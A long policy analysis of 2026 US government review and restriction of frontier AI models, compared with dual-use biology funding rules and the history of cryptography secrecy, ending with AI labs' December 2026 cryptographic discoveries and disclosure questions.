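Sacks objected that a voluntary review would eventually become a condition of doing business. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much institutional machinery it creates, and WilmerHale expects its terms to appear in government purchasing standards. If they do, a developer that refused the review would have to give up federal customers.

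The GPT-5.6 request supports Sacks's position, because officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time 24 days after Trump signed a clause against preclearance on 2 June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement to Gao as a "soft compliance" system. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

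The Fable directive does not support him in the same way. Commerce relied on a power that predated the order, so permanently cancelling the order in May would have changed nothing. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something close to this a few weeks earlier, arguing that without settled rules the government would still intervene, but through back channels and case by case.

Reviewing models before release delays each one but does not necessarily slow the country's progress. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and waits 30 days before each release. Every model reaches the public a month late, but releases are still three months apart, because the developer can use each model internally and start on the next one during the wait. The public loses a month's use of each model, and the developer loses a month's sales. These losses do not grow from one model to the next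 unless the lack of income or customer feedback during the wait holds back later work.

A queue at the reviewing agency would be worse. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be examining an average of two models at a time with 30-day reviews and six with the 90-day reviews in the original draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the staff to examine six. The critics of the May draft seem to have been right on this point, and the shorter window resolves much of their complaint.

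The two restrictions of 2026 were short, and there is no public evidence that they helped a Chinese developer overtake an American one. The lack of warning probably did more harm than their length. Anthropic's customers lost access to a product on a Friday evening, and foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without giving a reason. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this gives other countries a strong incentive to build their own models or buy from less restrictive suppliers.

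### A power to block, under published law

Anthropic responded to the directive by repeating, on the day it disabled the models, its view that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Five Democratic senators made a similar case before the August meeting, asking the White House for its criteria and for its basis for restricting Anthropic.

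A statute alone would not be enough, because the June directive probably rested on one. Congress wrote the export law to keep goods and technology from particular foreigners, and the law lets Commerce act in private. The June directive came without a published standard, a statement of reasons or a chance to reply. With a few days' notice, Anthropic could have shown Commerce that other models could do the same things, and the department could have checked this before cutting off every user.

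Officials can fairly answer that a few days may be too long to wait. If attackers were already using a jailbreak against a power grid, any sensible government would act before holding a hearing. This supports an emergency power with a short time limit and a prompt review, but it does not explain why the reasons for acting are still secret months after the emergency ended.

A published process would have required officials either to make a formal finding that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous to release, which OpenAI could have challenged, or to leave the release date to the company. Officials made an informal request instead, which left no decision for a court to review and allowed the White House to say later, as it did, that it had never decided anything.

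Some secrecy is justified in such a process. If the agencies published an exact threshold, an adversary could learn what American agencies are worried about, or a developer could train a model to score just below it. But the agencies could keep the benchmark classified and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal, which is roughly what Protect Democracy has asked for.

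There are reasons to be wary of Anthropic's position. A large company can afford compliance staff that a small one can't, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that regulation could end up letting only a few companies' models through. Congress is also slow, and Amodei himself has warned that AI could change enormously in the years it takes to pass a law. Until a law passes, the choice is between the existing framework and none, and the two are hard to compare while only the government and selected companies have read the framework.

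### When the customer is also the tester and the gatekeeper

The NSA has the most roles. It is part of the Pentagon, it helps to build the classified benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered. It is also a customer and has reportedly deployed Mythos. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to make frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals".

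The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and these roles can conflict during the 30 days of early access. If the agency uses a new model to find a flaw in common software, its defensive staff will want the software's maker to patch it, while its intelligence staff may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. The agency would then benefit from a longer period before others can use the model. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during early access, but any limits would be in the secret framework or in private agreements with developers.

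The government can also want different things from the same safeguards as a customer and as a tester. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", while Commerce took Fable 5 off the market because it had failed to refuse. These demands are compatible if soldiers get one version and the public another, but a laboratory still has to meet both to stay on good terms with the government.

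Commerce has fewer roles than the NSA, but it tests models through CAISI and can block them through its export bureau. Having both roles could be an advantage if the testers' findings guided the export officials. There is little sign that they did in June, at least at first.

The most serious suspicion is that officials used a safety power to punish a difficult supplier. Just Security noted that some people were speculating about this because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months before the export controls. The evidence that the export controls were retaliation is mostly timing, and is much weaker than the evidence in the supply-chain case, where officials put their complaints about Anthropic's public statements in writing. The comparison with OpenAI seems to support the suspicion, since OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and received a polite request,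 while Anthropic had refused them and received an order with a 90-minute deadline. But Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, which could also explain the difference, because officials who wanted to limit GPT-5.6 could simply ask for a delay. Commerce also had a specific report from Amazon, and it lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court.

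The 28 messages about trusted partners would help show whether agencies have favoured their own suppliers when deciding who gets a model early. The government is withholding them because it says the names come from the developers' confidential customer lists. If they do, companies that already buy from a large laboratory have a better chance of early access than a hospital or software project that does not, whatever the agencies intended.

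## How funders control dangerous research in biology

US agencies that fund biology have spent about 15 years writing rules for dual-use research, which here means work that could do serious harm as well as good. These rules are more detailed than any the US government applies to AI. They depend mostly on the threat that a scientist or university that breaks them can lose federal money.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

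The rules grew out of the dispute over the altered H5N1 bird flu virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011 (National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity [NSABB], 2012). By then the experiments were over, and the government could only try to influence how much the journals printed.

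The board is a committee of outside experts that advises NIH and other agencies. It concluded that a full description might let someone repeat the work to do harm, so it recommended that the journals omit the methods and other details. On 20 December the government asked both journals to do this, a step that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. It was only a request. The research was unclassified, and US policy is to keep unclassified basic research open.

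In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. They later extended the pause to about a year.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further scientific review. The majority thought nobody could misuse the information in the near term. According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, the six dissenters thought the details of Fouchier's study could endanger public health or national security. They also doubted one of its main benefits, helping scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, because these viruses might evolve differently and too much attention to the laboratory mutations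 could distract from more important ones.

NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's advice in April. But the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. Export law was therefore the only legally binding restriction on publication, and the US Commerce Department probably also used export law against Anthropic's models 14 years later. The Dutch government soon gave permission, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

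### The American rules since 2012

The White House issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. It required agencies to search current projects and new proposals for certain kinds of experiment on a short list of dangerous agents. If researchers could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could classify the work, withdraw funding or ask them to cut details from a paper. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities much of the job of finding such projects.

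In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists who already had grants for this research to stop, but did not require them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. That includes much harmless work, so policy concentrates on changes that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

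The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued a new review framework. An agency that wanted to fund a project "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an especially dangerous pathogen had to refer the project to HHS. The department weighed the risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund it.

A policy published in 2024 merged the systems for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. Researchers would check their work at the proposal stage and throughout the project, and NIH would have to approve a plan for reducing the risks before the work could begin or continue. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. According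 to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding after a review.

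A scientist must state in writing, before applying, whether a project falls into either group. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps analyse the risks and benefits. An official there certifies that the application is truthful. If the agency is interested in a project that needs review, it sends the full assessment to a new independent body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides. If funded research later looks as though it may fall under the ban, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

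Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's payments. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, a fraud law under which the government can recover three times its losses.

| Rule | Who decides | When | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Funding agency, with universities' help from 2014 | Proposals and current work | Agency can refuse or withdraw money |
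| 2014 pause | White House | New awards, with a request to stop current work | No new money |
| 2017 framework | Funding agency, after HHS review | Before the award | No award, or an award with conditions |
| 2024 policy | Funding agency, after the institution's review | Proposal stage and throughout | Loss of current or future money |
| May 2025 order | President, with agencies and grantees identifying projects | Current work and new awards | Suspension or end of funding |
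| July 2026 policy | Funding agency, after independent review | Before application, before award and throughout | Loss of money, exclusion for up to five years, possible fraud claims |

The new system was not yet working at the end of November 2026. The policy gave agencies until 17 November to tell institutions how to apply it, but a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change. Projects that NIH had already identified as possibly dangerous remained on hold.

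### Can reviewers act before the experiment?

In 2011 the board reviewed the bird-flu research after the dangerous experiments were finished. NIH had paid for studies of how the virus spreads, so a reviewer could have raised the problem when the teams applied for money, but no general federal policy yet required anyone to do so.

Newer rules moved the main check to an earlier stage, so this criticism no longer applies in the same way. Reviewers now have the difficult task of predicting what an experiment will produce. In January 2023 GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes GAO's finding that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so HHS could not be sure that it saw every proposal it should.

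The 2026 policy is meant to be more precise. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely. Competent experts could still disagree about many projects. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to 科技导报 (2026), a Chinese science magazine. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, accused the policy's writers of wanting to discourage all research on infectious disease.

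The policy requires scientists to stop and report within 24 hours if their work produces an unexpected danger. This can prevent a second experiment after the first has revealed the danger, but it depends on scientists recognising that danger and being willing to interrupt their own work.

### Research without federal money

A footnote in the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need further legislation, because the policy controls only federal funding. NIH's advisers had already found that privately funded research that could cause a pandemic happens largely out of sight, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue. In 2025, Trump ordered agencies to develop a strategy for research done without federal funding, as Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive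 order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research* explains. The 2026 policy, issued fourteen months later, left the matter to a working group.

However, a university that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report risky privately funded projects to its main federal funder every year. Nearly every major research university in the United States depends on this money. NIH similarly used its position as a funder in June 2025, when it asked grantees to disclose unfunded collaborations as well as their grants. Separate federal regulations control who may possess certain pathogens, regardless of funding.

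The main groups the rules don't cover are companies and private institutes that take no federal money and work with unlisted organisms. The policy "strongly" encourages them to set up similar checks. Not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal money later, but that gives little incentive to a company that never plans to apply.

Rules about buying DNA have a similar weakness. By July 2027 NIH grantees must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, but this condition does not apply to private buyers. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online DNA orders. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes their warning that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have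 kept biological weapons from people who want them. Both men run companies that could contribute to this danger, and a screening law would put most of the work on DNA suppliers, but it would also cover the private buyers that grant conditions miss.

### When the funder is also the reviewer

In the bird-flu case, NIH paid for the research, helped organise the board's meetings and received the board's advice. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the March 2012 meeting to favour publication. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reported that NIH denied this. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, so neither side's account comes from a neutral party.

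There isn't much evidence that NIH's interest decided the outcome. In December NIH had supported withholding details of research it had funded, which an agency trying to protect its grantees would be unlikely to do. Outside experts cast the votes in March, and a third of them opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The board also had revised manuscripts and a new government policy to consider, and it said the policy had informed its recommendations, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012).

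The 2017 framework created a clearer conflict, because HHS reviewed only the proposals that the funding agency chose to refer. An official enthusiastic about a project had a reason to interpret "reasonably anticipated" narrowly. It is hard to know whether this happened, because HHS disclosed little about its reviews. In February 2026 GAO recommended that HHS share key information about its reviews with researchers, Congress and the public, including what it had done to reduce the risks. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

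NIH also does its own research. The 2026 policy bans funding for re-creating extinct pathogens, such as the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. 科技导报 reports that a team led by an NIH scientist completed work of this kind in 2012.

The new independent review body partly addresses the problem. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it has to publish their names and an annual report. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared their work not dangerous. But the funding agencies set up the body, and it can only make recommendations to them. Agency heads can also request a faster review, normally within 30 days, for research that is "critical to national security", so reviewers could have less time to assess research whose results the government especially wants.

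Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to put independent oversight into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. A body that Congress created could have the power to refuse a project that the funder wanted.

### Grant conditions are fast

The usual defence of grant conditions is that an agency can change them much faster than Congress can pass a statute. Few people would want to wait for Congress if a new experiment seemed likely to start a pandemic. The events of 2025 support the claim that agencies are faster. NIH issued its first notice two days after Trump's order, and on 18 June it told institutions to review all their projects by the end of the month (Elliott, 2025). A bill to turn the same order into law was introduced on 3 June and went to two House committees, but had made no further progress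 six months later (Congress.wiki, 2025).

But the agencies were much quicker to stop research than to decide what could resume. The replacement policy was due in 120 days and took 441. The White House science office did not reply when Reason (2025) asked about the missed deadline. Meanwhile, 40 projects stayed on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology argues that bans this broad will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The society represents scientists who want the funding, but the tuberculosis projects suggest that its concern is reasonable.

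Rules that an agency can adopt quickly are also easy to discard. Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy when Trump ordered it revised or replaced, the day before it was due to take effect. A statute takes longer to pass, but people have more reason to build a system around it.

### Treating language models as dual-use research

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose extending the biological framework to large language models. They find an AI counterpart for each of the seven categories of worrying research that the biosecurity board drew up in 2007. Making a pathogen harder to treat or detect corresponds to building models whose behaviour people can't predict or control. Widening the range of hosts that a virus infects corresponds to making misuse so easy that many more people can attempt it. Re-creating an extinct pathogen corresponds to producing a model with harmful abilities that nobody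 planned.

They recommend using standard tests to check language models for deliberate abuse, having independent testers try to make the models misbehave, and publishing the results alongside each model. They also want an agreed division of responsibility among developers, the businesses that use their models, and the public. They don't want to prohibit research on language models. They think the label would have political value even without strong enforcement, because it would show that governments take the technology's effects seriously.

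The categories don't transfer very well to AI. A biologist usually proposes a particular experiment on a particular organism, so a reviewer can ask whether it is likely to produce one of the listed outcomes. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and almost any large model might acquire an ability that nobody planned. A category that includes every frontier model doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones need special care.

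Weighing benefits against risks would also be difficult for a technology with no specific purpose, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge, and they note that people can manipulate such comparisons even in biology. They describe how the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus added a statement about protecting public health late in revising their 2005 paper. An AI developer could just as easily promise that its next model will help cure diseases.

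The comparison works better for the timing of review. The June 2026 executive order on AI offers the government early access, but only after the developer has done most of the work. Fouchier and Kawaoka had also done most of their work when the board read their papers. The biologists' duty to check throughout a project, and to stop when something unexpected happens, would better suit accidents during internal testing, like OpenAI's in July 2026.

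Biology and frontier AI differ most in who funds the work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that dual-use rules rely on control over government funding, while the main AI developers get most of their money elsewhere. Five years without federal life-science grants could close a university laboratory, but the 2025 Pentagon awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were tiny compared with either company's revenue. The supply-chain risk designation threatened Anthropic with much larger losses, but it came from procurement law, not from a condition on a research grant.

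Grinbaum and Adomaitis also argue that language models are hard to govern because almost anyone can build one cheaply, which is true of small models but not of frontier ones. Only a few companies can afford the computing power to develop a frontier model, so a law aimed at those companies would cover far fewer organisations than the biology rules do, at least within one country.

Grant conditions could apply to academic research on AI. For example, NSF and DARPA could require a dual-use plan from every university team in their AI Forge programme. This might help if a team discovered a new way to defeat a model's safeguards, but it would have little effect on how companies train and release their own models.

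When the White House rewrote the biology rules in 2026, it left out most AI work. Purely computational research remains eligible for federal money, even if it involves designing new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The new checks apply once scientists propose to make or modify the organism, so a university team could use a federal grant to design a more dangerous virus on a computer and would not need to go through them until it proposed to build the virus. For the design stage, the policy provides only for a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

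## Whether secrecy makes dangerous discoveries safer

Reviewing research in advance can prevent some dangerous discoveries, but others will still happen, and someone then has to decide who is told. The usual reason for secrecy is that attackers could exploit a weakness before the owners of the affected systems fix it. Secrecy helps if the owners can fix the weakness before anyone else finds it independently. If someone else finds it first, the owners are in danger and most don't know it.

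### Repair time and rediscovery time

The comparison depends on how long it takes to repair the systems that matter and how long it will probably be before someone else finds the same flaw. Suppose the repair takes one year, and the chance of rediscovery is the same every month, with an average wait of ten years. The chance that nobody else finds the flaw during the repair is then e^(−1/10), or about 90%. If the repair took ten years, as long as the average wait, the chance would be only e^(−1), or about 37%, so someone else would probably find the flaw before the repair was finished.

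Secrecy can also slow repairs, because people who don't know what is wrong have less reason to hurry and can't tell what to fix first. Suppose owners would need two years to fix a flaw after full publication but five years if the details stayed secret. Publication would expose everyone for two years. Under secrecy, exposure starts only when someone else finds the flaw, and its expected length is R − D(1 − e^(−R/D)), where R is the five-year repair time and D is the average time until someone else finds the flaw. If D is ten years, the expected exposure is 1.1 years, so secrecy is better. If D is two years, it is 3.2 years, so publication is better. The two policies give equal expected exposure when D is about 4.4 years.

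This unrealistically treats every year of exposure as equally bad. Thousands of criminals who read about a flaw might do more damage than one spy agency that finds it, although the agency's victims might never learn that they need to respond. There are also usually options between full publication and silence, such as announcing that a flaw exists or naming the affected systems without explaining how to exploit it. Partial disclosure speeds up the repair but also gives rivals a reason to look for the flaw.

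### The attack IBM knew about in 1974

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the design team knew about a powerful, then-unpublished attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

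The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES repeatedly combines each message with the same secret key, which cancels out when the attacker compares the results. For messages a and b and key k, (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ marks where two strings of bits differ. The attacker can then predict how the difference will probably change as it passes through the cipher's lookup tables. Pairs of messages that follow the predicted pattern reveal information about the key.

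IBM defended DES by choosing tables that made it hard to predict how a difference between two inputs would affect the outputs. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference, so a prediction had at most a one-in-four chance of being right. An attacker needs many correct predictions in a row, and the odds of getting just ten are about one in a million at best. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir eventually published their attack on DES, they estimated that it would need about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

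After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the reasons for its design secret. Coppersmith explains that publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Outside researchers began using similar ideas in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, so the secret lasted 14 to 16 years.

The secrecy did little harm to DES users, because IBM had fixed the weakness before releasing the cipher. Users of other ciphers were less protected, and researchers used differential methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. IBM and the NSA could have warned NTT's designers, but an agency that reads foreign communications might well prefer foreign ciphers to stay weak. According to Coppersmith, the secrecy was meant to preserve an American advantage,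 so it had no natural end date.

Secrecy also led many people to suspect that DES contained a hidden "trap door". Coppersmith, who helped design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, wanted to dispel that idea, and the difficulty of Biham and Shamir's attack supports him. But the NSA had also tried to weaken the cipher by shortening its key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that, according to declassified documents, the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, recalls that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse DES when IBM submitted it, so outsiders could not easily tell which parts of the design to trust.

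Rediscovery can be much faster. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT independently invented the same system in 1977, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ's secrecy gave Britain a lead of four years at most. It also delayed the benefits of RSA, which protects information.

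We can't infer the typical wait from these two cases. We know about them only because someone later disclosed the secret, and other secrets may have lasted longer.

### Leonard Adleman's grant

The success of university researchers worried the NSA. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms-export law. The NSA denied involvement, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman, one of the speakers, that he could legally publish, but that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court convicted him. Hellman presented his students' work for them, and the government took no action.

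Inman then sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history described his bill as "dead on arrival". The NSA still had some influence over research funding. In 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, though the NSF reserved the right to fund them anyway (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

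In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He warned that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* gives Adleman's account, in which the NSF told him that, for "national security reasons", it could not fund the cryptographic part of his work, and Inman phoned soon afterwards to offer NSA funding.

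It was normal for an agency with a practical interest in a project to take over its funding, since the NSF had little to spend. But Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results, which the NSF had no power to do. His source of funding could therefore affect whether he would be allowed to publish.

Adleman protested, and the NSF approved his grant in December on the condition that he tell it at once about any result that might need classification and give it up to 60 days to arrange a review before he published. MIT found that this condition conflicted with its own policy and negotiated different wording for Rivest. His grant arrived in September 1981, about 13 months after Inman's letter. The NSA did not get control of either project, but its well-documented intervention caused a delay and led to a new restriction on publishing.

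The agency might have done more if it had acted earlier. In its internal history, it complains that it had approved an older NSF proposal from Rivest because the wording was too general for reviewers to "spot the threat". Rivest used that money to develop RSA, which later protected most encrypted internet traffic.

### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up a group of academics and one NSA lawyer to find a compromise. The group considered making everyone submit cryptography papers to the NSA, but rejected the idea because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

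Under a system recommended in 1981, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result.

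George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. In 1978 the government had ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret or face two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests. He argued that a voluntary system could become compulsory, and that companies and the public needed strong encryption more than the NSA needed weak encryption that it could read. The NSF's advisers also disliked the plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* quotes their demand for a "clean separation" between funding basic research and handling national security.

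By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and the authors resolved those concerns with the agency. The burden was light, but the system also seems to have caught very little. The agency worried more about a single "blockbuster" paper slipping through. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the system lasted about a decade and, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

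Conditions in 1982 were unusually good for secrecy. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography outside the government, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. With so few researchers, independent rediscovery was relatively unlikely, and one agency could read every paper.

Both sides later had some regrets. Inman found that foreign governments took up strong encryption more slowly than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that today he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could protect companies' secrets, citing the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs. Hellman's warnings about weak civilian encryption proved right, but he is troubled that he followed his ego instead of weighing the dangers of publishing. Researchers, like intelligence agencies, have a stake in the decision, though theirs favors announcing a breakthrough rather than hiding it.

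### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson examined the conflict between open science and national security. It found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the American technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) summarises the panel's conclusion that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. The panel also recommended limits on contract clauses that control scientific information.

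The Corson panel accepted restrictions in a small grey area between open and classified work, but only if several conditions held. One was that the United States was the only source of the information, or that any other source was a friendly country with equally good controls. This condition is close to a test of how soon a rival could get the same knowledge elsewhere.

President Reagan made much of this approach official policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the government should classify the results of fundamental research it funds if it needs to control them. Otherwise, it should not restrict how the work is conducted or reported, except where a statute requires it. This helps explain why officials could only ask journals to shorten the bird-flu papers in 2011.

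NSDD-189 offers AI laboratories little protection. It covers federally funded research whose results scientists ordinarily share, and distinguishes this from proprietary research, so it does not cover a company's self-funded work on an unreleased model. The directive also leaves export law in place, and the government probably used that law against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The December 2026 discoveries

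On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. These algorithms also rest on different mathematics from the older ones.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so they had always been there, but the post-quantum standards don't share them. Both companies "promptly reported" them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

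The companies have not named the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

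The government's role in disclosure is well documented, since the companies describe it themselves, but it is less clear who made the final decisions. The statement does not indicate that officials ordered the companies to withhold anything, and the companies had their own reasons not to publish an attack. Because the dates are secret, outsiders cannot work out how long the companies waited before the public warning.

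Other reports suggest that the government also influenced the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters story that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters' two anonymous sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. If they are right, the timing suggests that Anthropic may have made its discovery at least a month before the announcement.

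According to the same sources, the NSA has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and wants to see significant findings first. It may also limit commercial customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says the NSA has already "shut down" the laboratories' research, which is a stronger claim than saying they paused it when asked. The agency has shared its proposals with the companies but not the public, much as the government did with its framework for testing models.

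The 1981 system covered finished papers and let authors refuse. The new proposals would apply earlier, and a clearance requirement would let the government decide who could do the research. As Soghoian understands it, people who know about the discoveries have already promised to keep them secret. Experts who might judge whether the secrecy is justified would therefore not be free to explain their conclusions in public.

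Pausing research at the government's request is a cautious safety decision, unlike accepting the Pentagon's demands for fewer refusals. It reduces the risk that someone will leak or steal another attack. But it doesn't slow foreign researchers, and it may prevent American companies from finding the next flaw in time to fix it. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. Neither the companies nor the NSA is neutral, since the companies want to avoid restrictions and the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

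### How long is the head start?

Two laboratories separately made the same discovery within "recent months", which suggests that the head start may be short. A secret that one laboratory found through unrepeatable luck might last for decades, but once a second laboratory finds it, a third seems much more likely to do so.

However, the joint statement doesn't make clear whether the companies found the same weakness. If they did, one rediscovered the other's result. If the weaknesses were different, neither result shows how long a particular secret will last, but today's models may be able to find more flaws than anyone had expected.

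Suppose two groups found the same flaw three months apart. The simplest estimate of the average wait before a second discovery is then three months, but one gap is very little data. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from under one month to almost ten years. The two discoveries are still a good reason to worry, but they don't support a precise forecast.

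The time needed for repair is easier to estimate. The companies have given themselves about seven months from their announcement. An order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to replace quantum-vulnerable key exchange in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures (*White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*). These dates may change, because NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has called for a faster move and is reconsidering how long the older algorithms will be adequate.

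The table shows the chance that nobody outside the two companies finds the flaw before a repair is finished, counting from December 2026.

| Average wait for rediscovery | Seven-month repair | Four-year repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| One year | 56% | 2% |
| Four years, as with RSA | 86% | 37% |
| Fourteen years, as with IBM's attack | 96% | 75% |

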